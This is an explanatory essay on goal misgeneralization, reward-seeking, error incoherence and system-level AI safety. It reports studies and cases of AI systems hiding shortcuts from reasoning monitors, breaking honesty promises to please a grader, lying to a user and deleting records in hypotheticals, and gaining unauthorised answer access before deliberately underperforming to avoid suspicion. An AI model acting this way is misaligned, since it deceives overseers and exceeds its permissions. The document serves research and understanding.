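A learned goal can also be only partly wrong. In another of their experiments, agents earned points only for collecting apples, but could also pick up shields to protect themselves from monsters that chased them. One agent trained on 25-step games, in which monsters were nearly always present. In 200-step games, it kept collecting shields after the monsters had gone, and it gathered fewer apples than an agent trained on long games. It still gathered some apples, so its goal was not only to collect shields. Training on 100-step games was enough to fix the problem.

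### When a better world model does more harm

*The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (Ngo, Chan and Mindermann, 2022) explains why such mistakes might get worse as systems come to understand the world better. It considers a system that plans using two learned models: a transition model, which predicts what each action will lead to, and a reward model, which predicts how good each outcome is. The system predicts the results of many possible plans and picks the one with the highest predicted reward. Improving the transition model makes the system less likely to fail through incompetence, but if the reward model is biased, it also helps the system plan more effectively for the wrong outcome.

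Take an agent that manages a hospital's waiting list. During training, it could shorten the list only by getting patients treated, so its reward model learned to value a shorter list. It now also has permission to delete entries. The numbers here are invented:

| Plan | True value | Value according to the reward model |
|---|---|---|
| Open an evening clinic | 5 | 5 |
| Offer cancelled appointments to other patients | 3 | 3 |
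| Do nothing | 0 | 0 |
| Delete half the list | −20 | 10 |

If the agent cannot predict which action leads to which outcome, it effectively chooses at random, and the average true value is (5 + 3 + 0 − 20)/4 = −3. With perfect predictions and a correct reward model, it would open the clinic, worth 5. With perfect predictions and its actual reward model, it deletes half the list, worth −20. The same improvement in prediction therefore raises the true value by 8 with the correct reward model and lowers it by 17 with the actual one.

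This is an AI example of greater reliability making a system less safe. The expected-harm model gave a similar result but treated competence as a single number, whereas Ngo and colleagues identify which part of the system has to improve for the harm to increase. A developer who measured only how accurately the agent predicted outcomes would see steady progress even as the harm increased.

Ngo and colleagues argue that a system capable enough to understand what its developers wanted may still not adopt that goal, because training selects whatever goals earn high reward. Shah and colleagues imagine a scheduling assistant that learned before the COVID-19 pandemic to book restaurants for a woman called Alice. It knows that she would now prefer a video call. To get her to go to the restaurant anyway, it falsely tells her that vaccinated people can't catch COVID, and knowing more about her would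 make it better at persuading her.

The argument is clearest for a system with separate models of the world and of reward, and Ngo and colleagues say it is an open question how far networks without such parts plan implicitly. The argument also doesn't show that progress in general makes goals worse. The danger comes when training improves a system's skills but leaves its goal unchanged, and more varied training can improve the skills and correct the goal at the same time, as randomly placing the coins did.

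### Wrong goal or wrong training signal?

The CoinRun agents learned a wrong goal from correct rewards. OpenAI's model did exactly what its training rewarded, but the bug had reversed the sign of the reward. Langosco and colleagues suggest telling such cases apart by scoring the unwanted behaviour with the reward function used in training. An agent that runs past the coin scores nothing, so it has learned the wrong goal. The obscene text from OpenAI's model scored very well under the reversed reward, so the fault was in the training signal.

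Many researchers call a faulty training signal an outer alignment problem, and a wrong goal learned from a sound signal an inner alignment problem. Developers can address a faulty signal by correcting the reward. If the reward is already correct, they have to change something else, such as the range of training situations.

It is not always possible to tell which problem a model has. InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model trained on human ratings, gave detailed advice on stealing from a grocery shop. Shah and colleagues suspect that its training included few harmful requests, so "give an informative answer" earned as much reward as "give an informative answer unless it would do harm". But OpenAI had told its labellers to put helpfulness ahead of harmlessness. If they preferred the harmful answers, InstructGPT learned the behaviour they rewarded. One of its developers guessed that labellers had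 disagreed about such answers, and Shah and colleagues did not settle the question.

Google reported a clearer case of a wrong signal in October 2026. In a small training run, which was not part of any production model, a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. A shortcut here means a way of earning the reward without doing the task as intended. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, a series of posts on the forum LessWrong, quotes the results from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026):

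| Measure | Change during training |
|---|---|
| Frequency of words about shortcuts in the reasoning | Down 61% |
| Features of solutions associated with shortcuts | Up 26% |
| Share of shortcuts taken without mention | From 11.2% to 36.4% |

The 61% drop makes the model look much better behaved than it was. If the 26% increase reflects the number of shortcuts, then for every 100 shortcuts at the start there were 126 at the end. The number the model did not mention rose from about 11 to 46, while the number it mentioned fell only from about 89 to 80. These figures are rough because the three measures may not cover exactly the same cases.

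In a comparable run where the model's reasoning was no longer visible in this way, the model kept mentioning shortcuts at roughly the same rate. That suggests the penalty caused the drop, although two runs are not much evidence. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) gives the incident as an example of why Google does not penalise what its models write in their reasoning. A haulage firm that fined drivers for near misses recorded in their logbooks would have the same problem, since the easiest way to avoid a fine would be to leave the near miss out. Ngo and colleagues had warned in 2022 that penalising misbehaviour could teach a system which misbehaviour goes unnoticed.

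### Learning to please the grader

A grader is the automated process that scores a model's answers during training. Correct feedback cannot distinguish a model that tries to please its grader from one that tries to do what its developers want. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) found a way to tell them apart in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*. They trained two copies of a model on invented documents. One copy learned that the grader rewards completing the task while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty, and the other learned the reverse. The more the copies' behaviour follows what each believes about the grader, the more reward-seeking the model is.

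The team, from OpenAI and the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, applied this to copies of OpenAI's o3 saved at different stages of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward). These copies had received no safety training. In one test, the model had promised its supervisor that it would be honest, but could complete a coding task only by breaking that promise.

| Stage of training | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewards task completion | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewards honesty | Gap |
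|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late model would keep or break a promise, depending on which it predicted would earn a reward. It would have looked more honest than the early model in a test where the grader rewarded honesty.

Højmark and colleagues found a similar trend in 14 coding evaluations, where the invented documents concerned trivial matters such as which quotation marks to use. Later models sided more with the grader on average. When the documents described a conflict between two other parties, such as users and developers, the results changed little during training. That makes it less likely that later models had simply become more responsive to the documents. But the trend was stronger in some evaluations than in others, and the documents about honesty seem to have made models more honest whichever side the grader took in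 them.

Reward-seeking can fall into either category of mistake, depending on the grader. A model that learns to maximize the grader's score has learned the wrong goal if the grader is correct, but if the grader is flawed, the model is doing what a wrong signal trained it to do. Varying the training situations, the usual remedy for goal misgeneralization, also works badly here. Moving the coin in a few levels separates "get the coin" from "go right", but a model that correctly predicts what the grader will reward will score well in any new training situation.

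Why would training spread such a trait? *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) borrows the Price equation from evolutionary biology. Let z be how strongly an answer shows some trait, and w the weight that training gives to that answer. The average level of the trait then changes by

Δz̄ = Cov(w, z)/w̄ + E(wΔz)/w̄

where a bar means an average. The term with the covariance, Cov, represents selection. It is positive if answers with the trait tend to earn more reward, whether or not the trait is the reason. The other term represents transmission, or how the trait itself changes as training alters the model.

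Suppose 20% of a model's answers involve guessing what the grader wants. These answers earn a reward 60% of the time, and other answers earn one 50% of the time. If each round of training makes answers more common in proportion to their reward, the share that involve guessing rises to 0.12/0.52, or about 23%, after one round and, if the reward rates stay the same, to about 91% after 20. Real training does not follow this rule exactly, but the effect of a small advantage can grow over many rounds.

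*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* tests the equation on a model learning to solve math word problems, with rewards only for correct answers. The researchers tracked 15 features of the model's internal activity and trained only the layers after the one where they measured these features, which removed the transmission term. A feature's initial correlation with reward was associated with the direction of its change over 20 updates, but the size and course of the change varied. This supports the idea that traits can spread because they accompany success. The evidence about goals is only indirect, because the method did not require knowing what the features meant.

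Højmark and colleagues cite experiments in which training models to cheat for reward also made them behave worse on unfamiliar prompts. Such results are evidence of a changed goal only if the model's skills survive, because a damaged model might say alarming things at random. In their own test of gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model, the average shift towards the grader's preference rose from 33 to 86 percentage points after training to cheat. This helps to rule out random behaviour, which would have made the two copies more alike and so reduced the shift, but it does not establish that the model kept all its other skills.

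### Is there really a goal?

In 2023 the evidence for goal misgeneralization was much weaker. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI via Misaligned Power-Seeking* (Hadshar, 2023) judged it speculative and found no case of real-world harm. All the examples came from demonstrations, some with very crude differences between training and testing. The CoinRun result supports this criticism, since a realistic set of levels would probably have had at least 2% of its coins somewhere other than the end of the level.

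Hadshar also objected that researchers infer goals from behaviour. An agent that runs to the right may have no goal, only a habit that worked in training. This matters for predictions, because a habit may break down in a new situation, while a system with a goal may find another way to achieve it. But Hadshar acknowledged that the distinction may be misplaced. If a sufficiently capable system behaves as though it had the wrong goal, it is misaligned in practice, whatever is going on inside it.

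The permeable wall and invented documents experiments partly answer this objection, because in both cases researchers changed one thing to see what the behaviour depended on. Højmark and colleagues found that the late o3 model's honesty depended heavily on its beliefs about the grader, and that its written reasoning often made the choice explicit. This is much better evidence than a list of bad answers, but it does not show whether the model values reward for its own sake or pursues it for some other purpose. Their definition of reward-seeking deliberately covers both. They also treat reward-seeking as context-dependent, so a model may show it in coding tasks but not in ordinary conversation.

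A further objection is that a wrong goal will often cause visible failures. Hadshar gives the example of a system that learned to treat tumours photographed next to a ruler as malignant. It may be very good at spotting rulers but will be bad at diagnosing cancer, so a hospital that tests it properly will not use it. On this view, systems with badly wrong goals are unlikely to reach the public.

That argument works well for rulers and coins but less well for graders. A model that tries to please whoever is testing it will tend to pass the tests, and the model in Google's training run became less open about its shortcuts while apparently taking more of them. Højmark and colleagues also cite a case from Anthropic's documentation for Claude Mythos, in which a model gained unauthorised access to the correct answers and then deliberately submitted a worse solution because a perfect score "would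 look suspicious if anyone checks".

These results make it less safe to assume that testing will catch a wrong goal before release. They do not show how often released systems have wrong goals, because the o3 models had no safety training, Google's run was small, and Shah and colleagues acknowledged designing many of their examples to produce the effect.

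## Systematic and random error

An AI system can fail without pursuing a wrong goal. The agent that ran past the coin made the same mistake in level after level, but many failures of language models look more like random errors, and the same model often succeeds on a second attempt. If future systems fail mostly at random, the harm will resemble industrial accidents, whereas if they fail mostly in one direction, it will resemble the competent pursuit of a wrong goal.

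Jascha Sohl-Dickstein, an AI researcher, argued in the essay *The hot mess theory of AI misalignment* (2023) that more intelligent agents tend to behave less coherently. He had some acquaintances rank 60 animals, people, organisations and AI models by intelligence, and others rank them by how well their behaviour fits a consistent set of goals. Those ranked as more intelligent tended to be ranked as less coherent. But only 11 people did the ranking, and they disagreed widely about coherence. Sohl-Dickstein acknowledged that an intelligent agent may look incoherent only because people do not understand what it is doing.

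*The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, 2026) uses a standard statistical method to measure systematic and random failure on the same scale.

### Bias and variance

Suppose the right answer to a question is t, and a system's answer y varies from run to run around an average of ȳ. If E means the average over runs, then

E(y − t)² = (ȳ − t)² + E(y − ȳ)²

The left-hand side is the average squared error. The first term on the right is the squared bias, which measures how far the system's average answer is from the target. The other is the variance, which measures how much its answers scatter around their own average. In short,

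Error = Bias² + Variance

Error-incoherence is the share of the error that comes from variance:

Error-incoherence = Variance / Error

Hägele and colleagues score a set of questions by dividing the sum of the variances by the sum of the errors. A score of 0 means every error is consistent, and a score of 1 means every error is random.

Take three systems for which the right answer is 0:

| System | Bias² | Variance | Error | Error-incoherence | Error after averaging nine answers |
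|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always answers 3 | 9 | 0 | 9 | 0 | 9 |
| Answers 3 or −3 at random | 0 | 9 | 9 | 1 | 1 |
| Answers 4 or −2 at random | 1 | 9 | 10 | 0.9 | 2 |

The first two systems are equally inaccurate on a single try. Averaging nine independent answers divides the variance by nine, which cuts the error of the system that answers 3 or −3 from 9 to 1. Averaging doesn't help the system that always answers 3. The last system improves, but averaging can't bring its error below 1.

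Repetition and redundancy can make a system more reliable, but they can't correct a wrong objective. If a refund agent has learned to pay out as little as possible, nine copies of it will agree on a low figure.

### Voting with copies

The calculation assumes that the errors are independent. If every pair of the nine answers had a correlation of 0.5, averaging would reduce the variance only from 9 to 5. Language models often share errors, much as two computers running the same program do.

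*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports the results of 15 models on a multiple-choice benchmark. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. For 98.4% of questions, at least one model chose the right answer, but voting could not identify which one.

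Repeated runs of one model can be even more alike. In *AI Alignment for Digital Democracy* (2026), language models cast votes on behalf of individual people. Claude gave the same vote in all five runs for more than 99% of voters, and using five runs instead of one made no statistically detectable difference to the error for the worst-served group.

Voting can also make results worse. If a model answers a yes-or-no question correctly 60% of the time, a majority of nine independent tries will be right about 73% of the time, but if the model is correct only 40% of the time, the majority will be right about 27% of the time. *Beyond the Answer Key* (2026), a study of models that check mathematical reasoning, found that majority voting cut one score of the open model GPT-OSS 20B from 76% to 32% on altered problems. Voting was more useful for a model that researchers had trained for the task, presumably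 because its remaining errors were more random.

### The experiments

Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the open Qwen3 family, all from 2025. The researchers needed tasks with a definite target because bias is a distance from a target.

| Task | What the models did | Target |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA | Answered difficult science questions | The correct option |
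| MMLU | Answered general knowledge questions | The correct option |
| SWE-bench | Fixed problems in real software, using tools | Code that passes every unit test |
| Model-Written Evals | Answered questions about, for example, being switched off | The answer labelled as safe |

They collected at least 30 answers to each question. For GPQA and MMLU, they put ten sets of worked examples in front of the question and sampled three answers with each, so the variance reflects both sensitivity to the prompt and chance. Multiple-choice answers are not numbers, so the main analysis used a version of the decomposition designed for probabilities. A version based on squared errors gave similar results.

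The most consistent result was that error-incoherence was higher on questions where a model reasoned for longer or took more actions. This held for science, software and safety questions. For some safety questions, the researchers removed the answer options, which left no target and therefore no bias to calculate, but the answers still generally varied more when the reasoning was longer. In an example chosen for its high variance, Sonnet 4 switched between two answers on almost every try when asked a question about being disconnected.

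Models reason longer about harder questions, so difficulty might explain the pattern. To check, Hägele and colleagues split the answers to each question at the median reasoning length. Accuracy was similar in the two halves, but error-incoherence was substantially higher in the longer half. They found the same for the number of actions on SWE-bench.

This control removes differences between questions, but it does not prove that long reasoning causes random errors. A model may reason at length on a given run because its answer is already unstable. Or perhaps a short argument can support only one or two of the options while a long one can support any of them, which would be a property of the questions rather than the models. Telling models to reason for longer raised accuracy and slightly reduced error-incoherence in every model except Sonnet 4. This result is hard to reconcile with the idea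 that longer reasoning simply causes random errors.

On easy MMLU questions, the errors of larger Qwen3 models were less incoherent. On the hardest questions, error-incoherence stayed level or rose with model size, though the trend was noisy. Bias and variance both fell as models grew, but on hard questions bias fell faster. The results for Google's Gemma 3 were similar, but Meta's Llama 3 did not show the rise on the hardest MMLU questions.

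### A model trained to be an optimizer

A further experiment tested whether a model learns the right objective before it learns to pursue it dependably. Hägele and colleagues trained small networks, with between 47,000 and 5 million parameters, to imitate a program that walks downhill to the lowest point of a mathematical valley. The valley was the function

f(x) = ½(x − b)ᵀA(x − b)

where x is a position in four dimensions, b is the lowest point and the matrix A sets how steep the valley is in each direction. The networks learned from 20,000 of the program's walks, each 4,096 steps long. The researchers then placed each network at 4,096 starting points and let it take 2,048 steps of its own.

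Larger networks ended closer to the lowest point, but their bias shrank much faster than their variance, so a growing share of the remaining error was random. Hägele and colleagues concluded that the networks learned the correct objective faster than they learned to carry out long sequences of steps.

The networks were deterministic in this test, so the variance came from differences between starting points, not between repeated runs. They also learned from perfect examples of the right objective, so they had little chance to learn a wrong one. A small network that consistently stops short of the lowest point has a bias, but probably because it is not capable of going further.

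They also tried averaging on a real model, o4-mini, using 320 answers to each GPQA question. As the theory predicts, variance fell in inverse proportion to the number of answers averaged, up to 32, and bias did not change. They caution that averaging is often impractical for agents, because an agent usually cannot undo an action, such as sending an email, and start again.

### Three sources of error

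Bias itself can have two sources. Hägele and colleagues write

Bias = Bias_mesa + Bias_spec

Bias_mesa is the average difference between what the model does and what its training objective rewards. Bias_spec is the difference between that objective and what people intended. If people want 0, the training objective rewards 2 and the model's answers average 3, then Bias_mesa is 1, Bias_spec is 2 and the total bias is 3. The two can cancel out. If the model's answers averaged 0, the model would appear unbiased, even though its objective was wrong and it had failed to learn that objective.

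These terms have rough counterparts in engineering:

| Source of error | Engineering counterpart | Usual remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Variance | Random failure | Repetition or redundancy |
| Bias_mesa | Failure to meet the specification | Better or more varied training |
| Bias_spec | Wrong specification | A corrected objective |

The agent that ignored coins had a large Bias_mesa, and the model that OpenAI trained with a reversed sign had a large Bias_spec.

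Safety standards similarly distinguish random from systematic failures. *White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021) explains that ISO 26262, a standard for road vehicles, treats random errors as a hardware issue. Systematic errors have a definite cause, and engineers can remove them only by changing the design, manufacturing process, documentation or something similar. The standard considers only systematic errors for software, but the white paper points out that machine-learning models have random ones too. Standards of this kind do not separate Bias_mesa from Bias_spec as sharply. *Controls and Machine Protection Systems* (2016) counts mistakes in both the specification and the design as systematic faults, and warns that figures based on random failures cover neither.

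The match is loosest for variance. A random hardware failure comes from a physical process such as wear or radiation, whereas a language model's variance comes partly from a setting that makes it choose words at random. Suppose an engineer switched that setting off in the system that answers 3 or −3, and it then always answered 3. Its error would still be 9 and its objective would be no worse, but its error-incoherence would fall from 1 to 0.

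Bias_mesa also covers more than wrong goals. A model that makes the same mistake every time it does long division has a bias, even though its goal is to get the right answer.

Hägele and colleagues believed that misspecification (Bias_spec) was negligible in their tasks, which is reasonable when the target is the correct answer to a science question. They worried that where training objectives are poor, Bias_spec would become the main source of error as more capable models reduced the other two.

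Hägele and colleagues expect advanced systems to cause accidents more often than they consistently pursue goals that nobody trained into them. In a summary of the paper, they give the example of an AI that intends to run a nuclear power plant but gets distracted by French poetry. They still expect badly chosen training objectives to be a problem. They think research on such objectives, and on models that exploit flaws in their rewards, has become relatively more important.

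### Objections to the measure

RobertM, a writer on the forum LessWrong, argues in *Anthropic's “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case* that the technical meaning of "incoherence" has little to do with the ordinary one. The technical measure is a ratio, so it does not depend on the total amount of error. A system with tiny, almost entirely random errors would score as highly incoherent but could still be extremely effective.

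A system with high error-incoherence can also have a large systematic error. A system with a squared bias of 10 and a variance of 90 has an error-incoherence of 0.9, yet its bias is larger than that of the system that always answers 3. Anyone using the ratio to judge danger also needs the absolute bias and variance, and an estimate of how much harm each kind of error would do.

The ratio can even rise because a model is improving. Suppose a model passes a unit test with probability p. Its average error is 1 − p and its variance is p(1 − p), so its error-incoherence on that test is

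p(1 − p) / (1 − p) = p

A model that passes nine times in ten has an error-incoherence of 0.9, and one that passes once in ten has an error-incoherence of 0.1. The version for probabilities behaves similarly. If a model confidently picks the right option in 20 of 30 tries and the same wrong option in the other 10, its error-incoherence is almost exactly 1. If it picks the right option in 10 tries and the same wrong option in the other 20, the figure is about 0.5. The more accurate model scores as more incoherent, even though both split their answers two to one between two options.

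This makes the results on model size hard to interpret, because larger models are usually more accurate. It is less of a problem for the results on reasoning length. Accuracy was lower on questions that needed longer reasoning, and it hardly differed in the comparison within questions.

RobertM also objects that the abstract emphasises the cases where larger models were more incoherent, although in most experiments coherence stayed the same or improved with size. For Gemma 3, incoherence fell with size in four of the five groups of questions. One of the researchers replied under the post, agreeing with some of the criticism and saying that the term "coherence" had caused confusion and that some of the writing had overstated the implications for alignment. The team later revised its summary to describe the relationship between incoherence and intelligence as inconsistent, and the paper uses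 the more specific term "error-incoherence".

A more serious objection is that the benchmarks cannot reveal a strategically deceptive system. If a model deliberately gave the same wrong answer every time, the method would record a bias. But a model that hid its objective during tests would try to answer correctly, so its objective would add nothing to the measured error. If its unintended mistakes were entirely random, it could score as highly incoherent while consistently pursuing a harmful goal elsewhere. Hägele and colleagues accept that their method needs well-defined targets and that finding hidden goals is a separate problem.

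Random errors can have different causes, too. Another LessWrong post, *the hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes*, distinguishes agents that lose track of an instruction during a long task, agents that never look for information they need, and agents that have all the information but weigh it wrongly. It proposes repeating the safety-relevant information just before the decision, which should help only an agent that has lost track. Prompting the agent to ask for more information should help one that did not look for it. The post predicts that losing track explains most of the incoherence in long tasks, but reports no experiment.

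### Ambiguity and indifference

In the main later reply, *An Investigation of Model Coherence*, Graham, Barsheshat and colleagues (2026) reanalysed the raw data from *The Hot Mess of AI* and found that most conventional measures of consistency showed the opposite trend, with larger models more consistent. They also point out that a perfectly coherent agent may give varying answers because a question is ambiguous or because it does not care which answer it gives. For example, a diner with coherent values may order soup one day and salad the next because they like both equally.

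To reduce both problems, they wrote 175 short questions that were either high-stakes or had a clearly desirable answer. Each model answered every question 20 times, and another model sorted its answers into positions that no single agent could sincerely hold together. If p_k is the share of answers in group k, their measure is the entropy

H = −Σ p_k log p_k

which is 0 if all the answers are compatible. An even split between two positions gives 0.69, and e^H converts the score into an effective number of positions, in this case 2.

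Leading models from OpenAI and Anthropic averaged 0.06, or about 1.06 positions per question. Graham and colleagues do not conclude that these models are coherent, because they designed the test to flag only glaring contradictions. Their result is also compatible with that of Hägele and colleagues, since a model whose mistakes are rare but random would do well on Graham and colleagues' test and still have a high error-incoherence.

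Models that researchers had trained to misbehave, as stand-ins for misaligned AI, did much worse. One was a version of GPT-4.1 trained to write insecure code, which earlier research had found to be misaligned in many other ways. When asked 20 times who it was, it gave five incompatible kinds of answer, while the original GPT-4.1 always gave the same kind. Another model, trained on facts that matched Hitler's biography, was as likely to answer "Hitler" when a user asked "Who am I?" as when the user asked who the model was.

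In Hägele and colleagues' framework, these models' errors include a good deal of variance as well as bias. A high rate of harmful answers therefore does not establish that a model has a stable harmful goal. Some of the incoherence may come from damage to the models' general abilities, since the two least coherent models lost 16 and 20 points on a test of school mathematics. Mixing ordinary data into the training restored coherence in two models trained to give politically slanted answers about economics, but Graham and colleagues ran only a few such trials.

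## Safety of the model and safety of the system

Many safety engineers would say that although a component can be reliable by itself, safety is a property of the whole system of people, machines and procedures. Leveson holds this view about conventional software. A brake pad, for example, has a measurable rate of wear, but nobody can say whether it is safe without knowing about the car, the driver and the roads. Goals, learned requirements and error-incoherence are all properties of a model, so on this view knowing them is not enough to judge whether the model is safe.

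An aligned model is only one component of a system, and the system can still be unsafe. Suppose a hospital's AI assistant calculates doses from a patient's weight in kilograms, but the ward's new scales display pounds. A nurse copies the number from the scales, as the procedure requires, and the patient gets more than twice the right dose. The assistant was aligned, its arithmetic was correct, and the scales were accurate. A more capable assistant might have noticed that the weight was implausible, but scales that display kilograms would be a simpler fix.

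If the objection is right, it undermines the comparison between alignment and safety. Capability and alignment would both count as reliability, because they are properties of the model, which is one part of the system, and nothing measured on a model alone would count as safety.

### The charge that AI safety means reliability

Ladkin (2018), in *AI and safety*, a message to a mailing list for system-safety specialists, quoted a list of AI safety research topics ranging from poisoned training data and biased models to aligning a superintelligence with human values. He saw no connection between these topics and harm to the environment or damage to things, and wondered whether the researchers were "really talking about reliability". He said his colleagues had been pointing out this confusion between reliability and safety for three decades. His criticism was a little harsh, since the list also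 included preventing unwanted side effects and keeping systems under human control, which people presumably want because they fear harm.

*AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (2025), by Roel Dobbe of Delft University of Technology, responds to the *International AI Safety Report*, which 96 experts had published the week before. The report's glossary defines the safety of an AI system as "the property of avoiding harmful outputs", such as dangerous information, along with nefarious use and costly malfunctions in high-stakes settings. It defines a system as one or more models combined with components such as a user interface or content filters. Dobbe objects that this second definition leaves out people, and therefore remedies such as operator training, working protocols and bans on certain uses.

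Dobbe's main evidence that the experts confused safety with reliability is their conclusion that no current method can reliably prevent even overtly unsafe outputs. This evidence is weaker than he suggests, because the experts were saying that safeguards are undependable, which matters to the safety of any system. They also listed reliability problems separately from bias and loss of control, and they acknowledged a need for system-safety approaches, which Dobbe welcomes. It would be fairer to say that they looked for safety mainly in a model's outputs. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* now lists system safety assessment as a separate research priority.

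### Facial recognition and weather forecasts

Dobbe gives two examples to show that reliability and safety are different properties in AI. One is facial recognition, which has become steadily more accurate. A malicious user can use an accurate system to reliably identify members of a persecuted group, and reducing its error rate would make the persecution more efficient.

A facial recognition program can't distinguish a search for a missing child from a search for dissidents, so only the people and laws around it can prevent the search for dissidents. A language model, however, receives the user's request and can sometimes refuse it, so the model itself can provide some of the protection that Dobbe assigns to the wider system.

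His other example is weather prediction in aviation, where AI models make mistakes but flying remains safe. Crews receive real-time measurements, and pilots train for sudden changes in the weather. Suppose a forecast misses one dangerous storm in 20 and the crew, using radar, misses one in 50. If these mistakes are independent, both miss the same storm once in 1,000 storms. But crews may pay less attention to the radar when good weather is forecast. If they miss one in five of the storms missing from the forecast, both checks fail once in 100 storms, ten times as often.

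An unreliable component can therefore be acceptable if something else catches its mistakes in time. Dobbe's example includes this condition, because he says the broader system must be properly designed. The condition is easier to meet for a forecast, which a pilot can ignore, than for an agent that has already sent a payment.

### Is "safe general-purpose AI" a contradiction?

Dobbe concludes that "safe general-purpose AI" is an oxymoron. Following Leveson, he argues that a claim about the safety of software is meaningless without the context in which people use it. A general-purpose model has no particular context, so nobody can establish that it is safe.

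Dobbe also argues from complexity. Physical materials limit what a mechanical engineer can build, whereas software can keep growing until nobody understands what it should do, or even what it should not do. Leveson calls this the curse of flexibility. Dobbe regards large generative models as the extreme case because even their developers understand little of how they work inside. Companies that build products on someone else's model make the problem worse by further separating the programmers from the people who know the setting. For many safety-critical uses, he recommends simpler models or no AI at all.

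Because safety depends on context, the claims "this model is safe" and "this model is unsafe" are both incomplete. This does not mean that general-purpose AI is dangerous in every use. A hospital, for example, could assess a general-purpose model for one task, with fixed permissions and trained staff. Some safety claims can also be made without knowing each individual setting. A ladder maker does not know which walls its customers will use, but can show that a ladder is safe up to a stated load and at a stated angle. Nobody knows how to state equivalent limits for everything people might ask a general-purpose model to do.

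Dobbe's argument from complexity is therefore the more important one. It supports caution about systems that nobody understands. How cautious to be depends on what the system can do and how well people can check it.

### Starting from losses

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which Leveson and John Thomas set out in 2018, is the main method for analysing safety in this way. It starts from the losses that people want to prevent and works back to the decisions that could cause them, whereas many older methods start by asking which part might break. STPA describes a system as a set of controllers, either people or machines, that each take actions, receive feedback and rely on their own picture of what is happening. The braking software at Warsaw was a controller whose picture was wrong, because it treated an aircraft on the runway as still flying.

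Hagiwara, Fitch and Trapp (2026), in *Safety design guidelines for clinician–AI interaction in computer-aided diagnosis systems*, applied STPA to software that helps doctors make diagnoses. The analysis had four steps:

1. They listed four losses, including harm to the patient and delayed or incorrect treatment, and five hazards that could lead to them. In one hazard the doctor relies too heavily on the software, and in another the doctor is too averse to algorithms to use its advice. They turned each hazard into a constraint, such as "the doctor must not rely too heavily on the software".
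2. They drew the control structure. The doctor runs the software, asks for clarification, verifies the diagnosis and makes the final decision. The software proposes a diagnosis, and a separate module explains it.
3. They looked for unsafe control actions, meaning actions or omissions that could lead to a hazard, and found 12.
4. They asked why each unsafe action might occur and found 22 loss scenarios.

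In the third step, analysts go through the ways any action can be unsafe. The examples below apply them to a doctor's check of a proposed diagnosis.

| How an action can be unsafe | Example |
|---|---|
| Nobody takes it when it is needed | The doctor accepts the diagnosis without checking it |
| Taking it creates the hazard | The doctor misreads the explanation and rejects a correct diagnosis |
| It comes too early, too late or in the wrong order | The doctor checks after treatment has begun |
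| It stops too soon or goes on too long | The doctor looks at only one of several scans |

Several of these can happen when the software's diagnosis is right. In one of the loss scenarios, the software gives a technically correct explanation that does not fit the doctor's way of thinking, so the doctor misunderstands it. A test of the software's accuracy would not find this problem. However, Hagiwara and colleagues deliberately excluded faulty algorithms and poor data from their analysis, so their results don't show that interaction causes more harm than inaccurate software.

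From the unsafe actions they derived six design guidelines, such as encouraging appropriate trust and showing clearly when explanations disagree. They built a prototype screen that displays the software's confidence in its diagnosis and a score for how well different explanations of that diagnosis agree. High confidence with a low agreement score is meant to make a doctor look again.

A test of the agreement score used 40 images of moles and skin cancers. Two methods that highlight the important parts of an image had an average overlap of only 0.13, where 1 would be a perfect match. Two methods that rank medical concepts by importance agreed better, with an average similarity of 0.70. Scores of 0.4 or less counted as low. In an illustrative case, the software confidently classified an unusual mole as melanoma, and the low overlap of 0.363 served as a warning.

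That overlap was nearly three times the average. Given the reported average and variance, at least four in five images must have had an overlap below 0.4. A warning that appears for most patients would soon lose its effect, and the experiment did not test whether diagnoses are wrong more often when agreement is low. The researchers have not yet tested the screen with doctors in a formal usability study. The STPA part is more convincing because it identifies specific ways a doctor and an accurate program could fail together, although it does not estimate how often they would.

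*From Silos to Systems* (Rismani, Dobbe and Moon, 2024) applied the method more widely, to a simple statistical model, a reinforcement-learning system and a generative model, and found that it needed only a few adaptations. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) stresses that an AI can operate exactly as its developers trained it and still create a hazard. This is Leveson's claim that accidents happen without failures, applied to AI, though operating "as trained" can include pursuing learned goals that nobody wanted.

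*Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) derives the constraint that safeguards and oversight for advanced AI must always match or exceed the deployed model's actual capabilities and autonomy. Applying this constraint requires measuring what the model can do, so an analysis of the whole system still needs evidence about the model.

### What the engineering view leaves out

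Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *What Is AI Safety?*, argue against treating AI safety as a branch of safety engineering. In their view, research belongs to AI safety if it aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI systems, whatever its methods. A definition based on engineering methods would exclude much of the field's existing work, including philosophical research on alignment, theoretical arguments about whether intelligent agents would seek power, and proposals to license models according to the computing power used to train them. They also fear that companies could claim to be committed to safety while ignoring research that engineers would not recognise as engineering.

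This argument concerns the boundaries of a field and does not refute the claim that safety is a property of a system. Harding and Kirk-Giannini share the engineers' basic idea that safety is about harm. The argument also has less force against Dobbe than against a narrowly technical view. His account of system safety already includes law, politics and the attitudes of managers, so a licensing scheme would fit easily into it, though the theoretical work on agents fits less well.

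Safety engineers have always had to allow for people, who have goals of their own and sometimes ignore the rules, so Harding and Kirk-Giannini go too far when they add that harm from autonomous AI agents has no analogue in traditional safety engineering. But engineers have much less experience with a machine that might look for a way around its constraints.

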